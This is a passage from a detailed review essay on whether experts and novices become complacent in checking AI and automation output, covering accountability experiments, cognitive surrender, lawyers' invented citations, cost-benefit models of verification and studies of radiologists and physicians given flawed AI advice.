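If experts neglect checking because other tasks have more immediate consequences, attaching consequences to checking should help. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 with students who worked alongside an automated aid. Those who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

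The same idea had worked less well with professionals. In the 1998 study of pilots, the experimenters tried to make some of them more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. However, the pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Professionals may already feel as accountable as they are going to, so an experimenter's instruction would add little. Or conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making other pilots feel accountable might not change what they do.

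Le and Kunz studied complacency with generative AI in six experiments with a total of 1,370 participants. They define "AI complacency" as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output, which is narrower than Parasuraman and Manzey's concept because it excludes people who mean to check but get distracted. In the first experiment, participants played employees of a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contradicted information the participants had received. One said the shop was open around the clock, and the other offered free shipping on all orders, although only orders above $50 qualified.

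Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the posts to a manager. Others read that they were responsible only for basic verification and that no manager would look at the posts. People who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, by 0.30 points for each point of accountability. Each extra point of complacency went with about 75% higher odds of accepting the post about opening hours and about 60% higher odds for the one about shipping. Complacency was unrelated to accepting the two correct posts, so it does not seem to have been just a general willingness to accept posts.

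For employers who want to use these results, a limitation is that telling people they are responsible evidently reduces complacency only to the extent that they believe it. The analysis relates complacency to how accountable people felt, and the instructions raised that feeling only slightly in the first experiment, from an average of 5.63 to 6.07. Multiplying the two effects implies that the instructions lowered complacency by about 0.13 points. In a later experiment about a car dealership's promotional email, the instructions changed perceived accountability by 2.76 points, which implies a difference in complacency of about 0.8 points.

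Le and Kunz's second experiment, the most relevant to expertise, involved 160 people who worked in retail. They reviewed an AI-generated report on customer feedback that wrongly said customers liked the colour options, a subject the feedback never mentioned. Of the participants, 42 had over ten years' experience in the industry and 28 had less than two. Work experience was not significantly related to complacency, and Le and Kunz suggest that accountability matters more than such individual differences.

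That is some support for the view that experts are just as prone to complacency, but the estimate is imprecise. Holding complacency and the other measured factors constant, the estimated effect of each step of experience on accepting the false report was −0.06 in log odds, with a standard error of 0.05. The steps appear to be the paper's eleven bands of experience, from less than a year to more than ten years. If so, the non-significant result is compatible with anything from strong protection to mild harm, because the most experienced workers' odds of accepting the error could plausibly be between about a fifth and about one and a half times the newest workers' odds.

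Retail experience may also have been the wrong kind of expertise for the task. To find the error, a participant had to compare the report with the supplied feedback. Ten years in a clothes shop would not make an invented remark about colours look odd, since customers often comment on them. So although the experiment is a reasonable test of whether experienced workers pay more attention, it is a poor way to find out whether knowledge helps them notice an error.

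Greater familiarity with AI was sometimes associated with more errors. Among the retail workers, each extra point of self-rated readiness to use AI was associated with about twice the odds of accepting the false report. In the car dealership experiment, each extra point of prior experience with AI was associated with about 58% higher odds of accepting a false email. In the first experiment, however, experience with AI had no significant relation to accepting either of the false posts. These are correlations from secondary variables, so they are hints at most. They fit the suspicion that familiarity with a tool and knowledge of the subject have opposite effects on whether people catch errors.

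The fourth experiment tested the effect of competing tasks, which are central to the attentional account. Participants checked an AI-generated refund request that failed to mention a missing charger. Some read a detailed procedure and others a simple one, and some read that they had several other urgent tasks. Low accountability clearly increased complacency only when the procedure was complex and the workload high (0.37 points, 95% CI 0.15 to 0.59). In the other three combinations, the estimates ranged from about zero to 0.14, and none was distinguishable from zero. A busy professional who handles complicated cases works in roughly the conditions that produced the largest effect. But participants only read about the other urgent tasks rather than doing them, so the test was much less demanding than a flight simulator in which a neglected aircraft drifts off course.

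The effect of accountability also depends on who is answerable and for what. In the two remaining experiments, complacency reduced people's willingness to check AI output, especially when they worked on interdependent tasks, and people made fewer commission errors when they had to answer for the result rather than for following a procedure. A hospital that asks its pharmacists to tick a box saying "AI output reviewed" might therefore gain less than one that asks them to answer for the prescriptions. All six experiments measured people's responses to at most a handful of outputs in the scenarios described, so accountability may increase checking without preventing a decline over months of use.

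### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They distinguish this from using AI like a calculator, where the person delegates part of a task and keeps thinking about the rest. Their three main experiments used seven reasoning puzzles of the bat-and-ball type. Participants could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. The chatbot had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the intuitive but wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

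In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, they solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

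The 79.8% figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people. It excludes puzzles on which people did not consult the chatbot, and the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that many people give unaided. A participant who thinks of ten cents, asks the chatbot and gets the same answer has "followed" it without changing their mind. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large given that using the chatbot was optional.

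The third experiment gave some participants feedback, the lack of which is the last step in the attentional account. They learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right, earned 20 cents for each correct one and entered a lottery for a further prize. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Feedback and money together therefore about doubled the rejection rate, but participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment did not test feedback and money separately, and professionals who use AI at work rarely get either so promptly.

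In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice about as often (72.3%) as people with unlimited time (74.6%). If lack of attention were the main reason for surrender, one might expect a time limit to make surrender more common. But solving one puzzle quickly is different from doing several tasks at once, so this does not directly test Parasuraman and Manzey's account.

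None of these participants took part as experts. The researchers recruited them through a university laboratory and Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Some may well have been accountants or engineers, but the experiments did not compare people by profession or knowledge of the subject. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as significant for anyone who manages people. They may be, but applying results from puzzles to professional work is an extrapolation.

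Shaw and Nave measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the first experiment, people who scored higher were much less likely to follow wrong advice after consulting the chatbot. In the second, intelligence did not predict whether people followed its advice. Trust in AI was a strong predictor in both experiments. Intelligence is a poor stand-in for expertise, but the theory of cognitive surrender lists low domain knowledge among the conditions that make surrender likely, which suggests that expertise offers some protection. Citing cognitive surrender as evidence that experts are no safer than novices therefore goes beyond the experiments and contradicts the theory.

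The experiments also differ from the cockpit studies in how reliable the machine was. A chatbot that is wrong half the time gives people little reason to become complacent during the session. Participants who accepted its answers presumably brought habits and expectations from using AI elsewhere, and the same problem arises with any expert who has used a chatbot for a year before entering a study. With only seven puzzles and randomly timed errors, the experiments were not suited to tracing how such habits develop.

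### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers who file briefs citing cases that an AI made up are a familiar example of expert complacency. A database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists more than 1,400 cases from the past three years in which courts have addressed AI errors. Scientific American reports that the number had seemed to be growing exponentially, but had levelled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that one of his citations was invented and promised that it wouldn't happen again. According to one of the justices, he then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence".

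These lawyers had most of what should protect an expert. They knew what a citation was for and how to look one up, and they risked a public sanction for getting it wrong. In *The silent threat of AI complacency*, Wright (2026) mentions an Australian lawyer who was sanctioned in late 2025 over false citations and admitted that he had not verified the contents. Such cases show that experts do not always check, even when checking is easy and the stakes are high. They may also struggle to recognize an invented case, because it can have a plausible name, court and date.

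The cases don't show how common this failure is among lawyers, because courts never see the false citations that lawyers find and delete before filing. If each decision concerns one filing, 400 decisions a quarter could come from 4,000 AI-assisted filings, a failure rate of 10%, or from 400,000, a rate of 0.1%. We don't know how many lawyers used AI and checked its output, or how many false citations nobody has noticed.

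For the same reason, the rise and levelling-off of the count are weak evidence for or against verification decay. The number of decisions could have risen because individual lawyers were checking less, because more lawyers were using AI, or because judges and opponents had become better at spotting invented cases. It could also have levelled off while checking declined, if chatbots were inventing fewer cases. Showing decay would require following the same lawyers over successive filings and recording what they looked up.

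The database does not provide a ready comparison with novices either, although it includes people who represented themselves in court. Lawyers and laypeople file different numbers of documents and use AI at different rates, so simply counting each group would be misleading. Even after adjusting for those differences, a lawyer who had an assistant check the citations would look more careful than a layperson who had no one to ask, regardless of how much either knew about the law.

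## The case that checking less is a reasonable response

A person who checks a reliable system less and less often may be using their time well. Neville Moray objected on these grounds to treating missed failures as complacency, in work with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and alone in 2003. In their view, nobody can call monitoring complacent without first working out how much monitoring would be best. Someone watching six instruments looks away from five of them whenever they look at one, so an instrument that rarely shows a fault should be checked less often. An operator who checks it as often as they should will still miss an occasional fault, without having done anything wrong.

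Moray called monitoring "eutactic" when it is done at the best rate, complacent when it is done less often, and sceptical when it is done more often. For a very reliable system the best rate is low, so a low rate of checking, or a drop to a low rate, is not by itself evidence of complacency. He and Inagaki also thought the word "complacency" was unfair to operators. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their remark that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

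The same point applies to AI output. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, imagines an AI that is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% of the time and wrong 10% of the time. Suppose that accepting its answers unchecked is the best policy, given the effort checking takes. A user who follows that policy will still average 0.15 points per answer on a measure of over-reliance that counts one point for each wrong answer accepted and half a point for each partly right one. So counting the errors people accept isn't enough to determine whether they should have checked more.

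Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best rate of checking for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applies the result to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the model recommended, but they became more efficient over time. This supports Moray's case, because growing complacency would have made them less efficient. But the best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was, so in that task a good record did not justify checking less often.

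### A rule for deciding when to check

For someone reading AI answers, one can write the argument as a rule. Check an answer when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the error rate the person believes the system has, *d* is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *L* is the loss from acting on an error, and *c* is the cost of a check. The left side is the expected loss that a check prevents. Checking stops being worthwhile once *p* falls to *c*/(*dL*).

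Expertise enters through *d* and *c*, because experts' checks find more errors and take less effort. Suppose an expert and a novice face the same loss and have the same initial belief about the chatbot (all the figures are invented):

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a check finds an error, *d* | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Cost of a check, *c* | 1 | 3 |
| Loss from an error, *L* | 50 | 50 |
| Believed error rate at which checking stops | 2.2% | 15% |
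| Clean checks before stopping | 40 | 2 |

The initial belief is a Beta(1,4) distribution. Each person begins as if they had already seen one wrong answer and four right ones, so they expect an error rate of one in five. Each clean check counts as another right answer, so after *n* of them the expected rate is 1/(5 + *n*). For the novice, it falls from 20% to 16.7% after one check and to 14.3% after two, which is below 15%, so the novice stops. The expert's expected rate doesn't reach 2.2%, or one in 45, until about the fortieth check.

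Now run an experiment with 30 tasks, in which every answer is right. The expert checks all ten answers in each block of ten. The novice checks two in the first block and none after that. A researcher would report zero decay in the expert and rapid decay in the novice, and might well conclude that expertise makes people more vigilant. But both are following one rule. With 60 tasks, the expert's line would have stayed at 100% for four blocks and then dropped to zero. (Real people presumably taper off instead of stopping dead.)

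The expert's willingness to keep checking also depends on having little prior experience of the tool. An expert who had made 40 checks before the experiment and found no errors would check nothing from the first task onwards. Experience may also make people better at noticing how reliable a system is. TU Delft's lecture slides *Cyber Ergonomics Sampling Behavior* cite a 1986 finding by Moray that practised observers were more sensitive to the statistics of the signals they watched. If that carries over to chatbots, regular users should cut their checking sooner when a system is reliable enough to justify it.

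Under this rule, experts should keep checking dangerous answers for much longer than trivial ones. If an error about warfarin does 5,000 units of harm instead of 50, the expert should go on checking until the believed error rate falls to about one in 4,500, which would take nearly 4,500 checks that find no error. So someone who checks less for good reasons should drop the checks on trivial answers first. The rule can also be compatible with the attentional account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, since checking is more of a burden when customers are waiting. The two differ over whether busy people stop checking because it is no longer worth the trouble or because their attention is elsewhere.

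### When some of the answers are wrong

Suppose instead that 10% of the chatbot's answers are wrong. A novice who checked every answer would notice an error in 4% of them, and an expert would notice one in 9%. The novice's 4% is well below the 15% at which checking is worthwhile for a novice, so novices stop checking, about 92% of them after noticing no error in their first two checks. The expert's 9% is well above the expert's threshold of 2.2%, so experts keep checking, except for the roughly 2% who notice no error in 40 checks.

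Caught errors again remind people to check, and under the rule they should, because each one is evidence that the next check will be worthwhile.

The novice also mistakenly counts every answer that passes a check as right. Passing a check that finds only 40% of errors is weak evidence that an answer is right. A novice who allowed for this would stop after six checks instead of two, while an expert who did the same would stop after about 45 instead of 40.

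The novice mistakes the share of answers they notice to be wrong for the true error rate. At a true rate of 10%, this does no harm, because a check would prevent an expected loss of only 2 and cost 3. At 20%, a check would prevent an expected loss of 4, so the novice ought to keep checking, but they would notice only 8% of answers to be wrong and stop. In the long run, this novice stops too early whenever the true error rate is between 15% and 37.5%. The expert does so only between roughly 2.2% and 2.5%.

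Even if it is reasonable for the novice not to check the chatbot's answers, it may not be reasonable to use them. At an error rate of 10%, accepting an answer unchecked carries an expected loss of 5. If the novice could ask a pharmacist at a cost of 4, that would be better than either accepting the answer or trying to check it. The rule compares only checking with accepting, but a novice with poor checks and high stakes often has a better third option. Defenders of checking less tend to assume that the person is right to rely on the system in the first place, which has to be shown separately.

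### Whoever stops checking also stops learning

Once the novice stops checking, their estimate of the error rate stays at 14.3%. The chatbot could become much better or much worse, and the novice would not know unless an error caused trouble that someone traced back to the chatbot. The unlucky expert who stopped after seeing 40 error-free answers from a chatbot with a 10% error rate is also relying on a belief they no longer test.

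The simple rule is flawed because it values a check only for the error it might catch in the current answer. People can also use a check to judge how reliable later answers are likely to be. For someone who expects to use the chatbot a thousand more times, that information may be worth more than catching the error, so it is reasonable to keep checking for a while after *p* × *d* × *L* has fallen below *c*, and occasionally after that. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm the steps of an AI agent's work, reaches a similar conclusion. As errors become rarer, checking matters less for catching them and more for keeping the user's trust accurate.

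People escape the trap if they find out whether the answer was right without having to check it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) models people who judge claims with an AI's help. After every answer, they see an explanation that shows whether the AI's verdict was correct, so they keep learning how reliable the AI is. But in the model, people who read the explanation without having checked the claim learn only a small fraction as much about how to judge such claims as people who checked. So even with perfect feedback about the AI, people who stop checking may stop improving at the subject, which matters most for novices who hope to become experts. A pharmacist at a counter usually gets no such explanation, and so risks no longer learning either how reliable the AI is or how to judge its answers.

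Biswas built the trap into a simulation and added colleagues. Each of 400 simulated people faces 100 tasks, and on each task they solve it alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They usually choose whichever option looks best given their beliefs about the AI. Verifying shows them how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker signal that makes the AI look better than it is. With a poor AI, people who learned from verification ended with average trust of 0.497 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.534 for those who did not. The difference is small, so the trap alone does little harm in this model.

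Colleagues had a much larger effect. The simulated people could see others accepting answers unchecked, which made it more attractive to do the same. As this social influence grew stronger, the share who verified fell from 29% to 0.2% and over-reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52, although neither the AI nor the people had become any worse. Verification fell smoothly, with no tipping point, so Biswas expects such a decline to be hard to notice in practice.

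Biswas then tried three remedies on a population that faced hard tasks, a poor AI and moderate social influence. "Regret" in the table is how much people lost compared with someone who knew the true odds of every option.

| Condition | Share who verify | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking costs a quarter as much | 12% | 0.24 |
| Weaker influence from colleagues who don't check | 17% | 0.20 |
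| Colleagues can see each other checking | 100% | 0.07 |

Making checks easier was the weakest remedy, which seems to count against the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, but the remedies were not tested at comparable strengths. Seeing others check had more than three times the effect of seeing them not check, and Biswas reports that a weaker version of this effect led to only a partial recovery. A separate analysis in the same paper found that the difficulty of checking affected over-reliance more than any other factor tested under those hard conditions. The safer interpretation is that making checks easier doesn't help much while everyone nearby is skipping them.

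*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) gives easy checking a much larger role. In its model, people can find things out alone, ask an AI, or ask and then check. What they write trains later versions of the AI. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and finding it out alone uses up 0.3 of that value. If nobody checks, the population settles where the AI is right 70% of the time, and people are no better off on average than if they had all worked alone. If checking uses up 0.07, the model's formula gives a stable mix of people who check and people who just ask, with the AI right 90% of the time, provided there are enough checkers to sustain that accuracy.

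The two models disagree largely because they leave out different things. Biswas holds the quality of the AI fixed, so checking benefits only the person who does it, and the effect of copying colleagues can outweigh that benefit. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* assumes that checkers improve the AI for everyone and that people respond only to payoffs. Neither model uses data on how real people check. In the second model, some people can reasonably check nothing, but only because others still check. An office will not get the benefit of others' checking if everyone there assumes a colleague has probably looked.

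### The advice to "always verify"

Universities and employers commonly tell people to use AI but always verify its output. In the 2026 essay *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, Rowe argues that this advice defeats itself. He thinks the people who give it hope that students who check everything will find errors and learn to distrust the AI. That worked while the errors were crude and frequent. As AI improves, the remaining errors are rare, fluent and plausible, and they tend to be in areas that were always hard to check. Students check, find nothing and trust the AI a little more. Because checking takes effort and nearly always goes unrewarded, the habit fades. Rowe calls this an extinction schedule, after the way learned behaviour dies out when it is no longer rewarded.

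Rowe compares relying on AI with relying on a satnav. People trust a satnav without checking it because they soon find out if it is wrong, they know what to blame, and the mistake loses them ten minutes. An error in a student's essay may never be noticed. Rowe would rather teach students which claims they can check independently and which they can accept only by trusting the source, and have them practise checking in cases where it does turn up errors.

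The essay contains no data, and it doesn't separate deserved trust from misplaced trust, as the decision rule does. If the AI has improved, some of the students' extra trust is deserved, and it is reasonable for them to check less. Their trust is misplaced only to the extent that they count missed errors as right answers, as the novice in the example does. Extinction of the checking habit may also be slower than Rowe suggests. In laboratory studies, habits that were rewarded only occasionally usually outlast habits that were rewarded every time, so a student who catches an error once a month may go on checking for quite a while.

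Rowe's point about which errors remain is stronger, and it affects experts too. He says he finds checking AI output slow and often inconclusive, even in areas where he is confident of his judgment. In terms of the rule, a better AI may lower *d* as well as *p*. Suppose the chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the remaining errors are subtle enough that the expert's checks find only half of them instead of nine in ten. Before the improvement, the expert checked everything, and errors got through in 1% of answers. Now a check would prevent an expected loss of 0.5 but cost 1, so the expert stops checking, and errors get through in 2% of answers.

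By the expert's own measure, the total loss per answer from checking and errors has still fallen, from 1.5 to 1. But twice as many wrong answers get through, even though the AI is better and the expert has behaved reasonably throughout. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which models how long workers should spend checking, contains a milder version of this result. If every extra minute of checking removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, workers with accurate beliefs respond to a better AI by checking for less time, and the share of errors that escape stays the same. Whether that is acceptable depends on who suffers from the errors.

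### Where the argument runs into trouble

The argument defends only people who check at the best rate, and many probably check less than that. In experiments that measure how much participants need to look up, they often look up less, even when told to check. A defender can reply that an instruction doesn't make errors more likely or checks easier, so people who ignore it may still be checking at the best rate. This reply holds only if their beliefs about the error rate are roughly right, and a short run of good outcomes is a poor basis for those beliefs when the stakes are high.

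Aerossurance describes a near miss on a railway line near Doncaster in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their worksite safely in the morning while trains were running, and after lunch they assumed they could do it again. One safe walk was almost no evidence about a risk that might kill them one time in a thousand. The whole team later agreed that complacency had been a factor. Their behaviour could equally be described, as the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones recommends, as weighing a small saving against a danger they had badly underestimated. Either way, they should have arranged for the trains to stop.

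Underestimating the error rate also does more harm than overestimating it by the same factor. In *Counting the Bandages*, someone who still does some checking but believes errors to be *m* times rarer than they are suffers a loss proportional to *m* − 1 − ln *m*. This formula gives 6.7 for someone who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are, and 1.4 for someone who believes they are ten times more common. A person unsure of an AI system's reliability should therefore lean towards checking too much. But workers who trust the AI too much finish sooner, so an employer who measures only the time AI saves will count their over-reliance as a gain.

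A second difficulty is that the loss often falls on someone else. The rule uses only the loss that the person takes into account, and it is the patient who takes the ibuprofen. Suppose that an error causes a total loss of 50, but the pharmacist bears or cares about only 10 of it. Checking is then worthwhile only if the pharmacist believes the error rate is above 11%, instead of 2.2%, and the expert in the example stops after 4 clean checks instead of 40. *PA-User* (2026) simulates a reader who accepts, verifies or discards each item according to trust, effort and stakes, with the stakes set at 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday questions. In the extreme case, where the stakes are zero in every subject, the simulated reader accepts everything.

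So a decline in checking can be reasonable for the pharmacist and bad for the customers. Professionals usually care about the people they serve, and holding them accountable for the outcome shifts more of the loss onto them, which may be part of why accountability reduced complacency in Le and Kunz's experiments. But *L* has to include everyone's loss when we judge whether a decline is acceptable. An employer or a patient will use a larger *L* than the professional using the AI, which may explain much of the disagreement over whether a decline is complacent or reasonable.

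The hardest problem for the argument is that the AI may change after people stop checking it. Developers update most chatbots, sometimes without the user noticing, and a person's questions may also drift into areas where the chatbot is weaker. Moray's operators could at least assume that the instrument they had learned to trust hadn't changed. Biswas's simulation holds the AI's quality constant, so it can't show what happens if that quality changes after a population has stopped checking.

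If an update raises the error rate to 10% after the expert has stopped checking at 40 clean answers, each unchecked answer carries an expected loss of 5. Checking it would reduce the total to 1.5, including the effort of checking. But the expert has no reason to start again, because the only evidence of the change is in the answers that nobody is checking. Continuing to check one randomly chosen answer in 20 would have taken effort equal to a loss of only 0.05 per answer, and a single noticed error would push the believed error rate back above 2.2%. On average, it would take about 11 spot checks to notice one, by which time the expert would have received some 220 answers, about 22 of them wrong. Checking one answer in five would cut the wait to about 55 answers and raise the effort to 0.2 per answer. If the developer announced the update, the expert could return to the original one-in-five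 belief at once and check the next few dozen answers in full.

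## Do experts accept fewer wrong AI answers than novices?

In experiments where researchers planted errors in an AI system's advice, experts usually accepted fewer wrong answers than novices, but the size of their advantage varied a great deal, and in one study they had none. Most of these experiments used medical images, because researchers can establish the right diagnosis in advance and recruit anyone from first-year students to senior specialists.

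### Wrong advice about medical images

The largest difference between experts and novices comes from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard BI-RADS categories, which grade how suspicious a breast image looks. For each image, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

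The most experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still answered wrongly more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites the study as evidence that even long experience is not full protection, which seems fair. The middle group did hardly better than the beginners, so whatever protected the most experienced radiologists seems to have taken a long time to develop. The study compares right suggestions with wrong ones but does not compare either with no suggestion, so some of the gap between them may be due to right suggestions raising everyone's accuracy to 80%.

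In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Three were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists, and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with AI software and once without, which makes the harm from the software's mistakes easier to isolate. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

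Working alone, the residents rated 19 of 30 such places as certainly free of an aneurysm. When they saw the software's false marks, they rated only 7 of 30 that way. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced group and stayed at 19 for the neuroradiologists. With the marks, the residents also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these places, up from 9. There were only three neuroradiologists, so their unchanged count is weak evidence that such specialists are immune to false marks.

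The software's false marks were also errors that the experts were well placed to catch, because a mark draws the eye to one spot and a neuroradiologist can usually tell a harmless loop of artery from an aneurysm by looking at it. Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm, an error that a radiologist can catch only by searching unmarked areas. Many of the readers assumed that the manufacturer had designed the software to miss very little and showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. All three groups also read faster with the software. The neuroradiologists took 118 seconds per scan instead of 154, or 23% less. They may have found the important places sooner, or they may have searched the rest of the scan less thoroughly. If they searched less thoroughly, they could have been prone to omission errors like those of the air traffic controllers,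 even while making none of the residents' commission errors.

Two of the radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. An expert can therefore recognise a wrong output and still act on it. Experiments without real patients or legal risk will tend to miss this kind of over-reliance.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. The participants judged whether X-rays of arms and hands showed anything abnormal, such as a fracture. Each saw three examinations drawn at random from a set of 21. They gave an answer unaided, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally saw its verdict and percentage confidence. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell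 by 9.6 percentage points (from 59.0% to 49.4%) and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3 points (from 68.6% to 64.3%).

The harm to the radiographers looks about half as large as the harm to the students, but this comparison rests on very few decisions. The students made 53 final decisions about examinations that the AI had got wrong, and the radiographers made 39, so the falls amount to roughly five decisions for the students and two for the radiographers. The accuracy of the two groups did not differ significantly in any condition. The AI was also unusually poor, with only 12 of its 21 verdicts correct, and both groups' average trust in it fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5 during the study. Their responses to it are therefore not a good guide to how they would treat an AI that is usually right.

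The largest of these experiments, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
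| Right diagnosis both times the advice was wrong | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Everyone received two pieces of wrong advice, so these shares imply that the radiologists misdiagnosed about 50% of those cases and the other physicians about 62%, though a few may have rejected the advice and then made a different mistake. The radiologists' 12-point advantage is smaller than the gap in the mammography study, but it comes from a much larger sample. The mammography study also compared radiologists only with one another, whereas comparing them with doctors from other fields is closer to comparing experts with novices.

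### Years of experience and skill at the task

Yu and colleagues (2024) reached an apparently contrary result in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They analysed how AI assistance changed the performance of 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists the assistance would help.

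This is compatible with experts accepting fewer errors. Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of assistance, in which the gains from right advice offset the losses from wrong advice. A beginner who follows nearly everything may gain a lot and lose a lot, while a veteran who follows little may gain and lose little, and both could end up with the same net effect. The residents in the aneurysm study come close to this pattern. With the software they found every aneurysm, compared with 69% when they worked alone, but they correctly cleared 66% of the patients without one instead of 81%. (The second change was not statistically significant.)

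All 140 participants were radiologists, so the study could not compare them with people outside the field. A smaller study by Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists did better than other physicians when the advice was wrong. As in the larger study, years of experience did not significantly predict who within either group would accept wrong advice, and neither did any other personal characteristic the researchers measured. Training in a task seems to predict resistance to errors better than years spent doing it. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that experience produces skill only under favourable conditions. A hospital that relies on its longest-serving staff to check AI output may therefore be choosing the wrong people.

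### Physicians and language models

A chatbot gives reasons with its answer, and these may persuade a physician who would have ignored a bare mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports the clearest test with experts so far. In this trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes for six cases and could also use conventional references. Those given error-free chatbot suggestions scored 84.9% on a rubric that covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. Those given flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones.

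These averages cover all six cases, but only three had flawed suggestions. If the harm was confined to those three, it averaged about 28 points per case. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The others could not have been misled by it, so the effect on those who did consult it was presumably even larger.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source would have the same effect. Physicians who read a wrong suggestion from a senior colleague or a textbook will probably also do worse than those who read a correct one. The trial compared flawed ChatGPT suggestions with error-free ones, so it shows that the errors did harm, but not that they did harm because a machine made them, which the term "automation bias" also implies.

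A third group of physicians would settle the matter if they received the same flawed suggestions, word for word, but believed that these came from a human colleague. If their scores also fell by about 14 points, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right, and the trial would be evidence about bad advice in general. If their scores fell by much less, the difference would be due to the AI label. A fourth group, with no suggestions, would show whether physicians with flawed suggestions did worse than they would have done alone.

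Gaube and colleagues had already run a similar experiment with chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all of the advice, and the researchers randomly labelled it as coming from an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but the label had no significant effect on accuracy, either for them or for the other physicians. Wrong advice was about equally harmful whoever the physicians thought had given it. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu but doesn't prove them right, because the result for the non-radiologists was close to the conventional threshold for significance (p = .08) and the advice was short, without the fluent argument a chatbot supplies. However, in a follow-up that used the same materials but only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*,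 non-radiologists were more accurate when the advice carried the AI label.

Whether a colleague would have misled a physician just as much matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since it makes no difference to the patient. If physicians defer to advice in general, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI will do little, and it might work better to have them write down their own diagnosis before they see anyone else's. The question also matters for comparing experts with novices, because an expert who accepts a wrong answer from a chatbot may be no more careless than they have always been with a trusted colleague.

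Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Unlike in the first trial, both groups received the flawed recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. The treatment group scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

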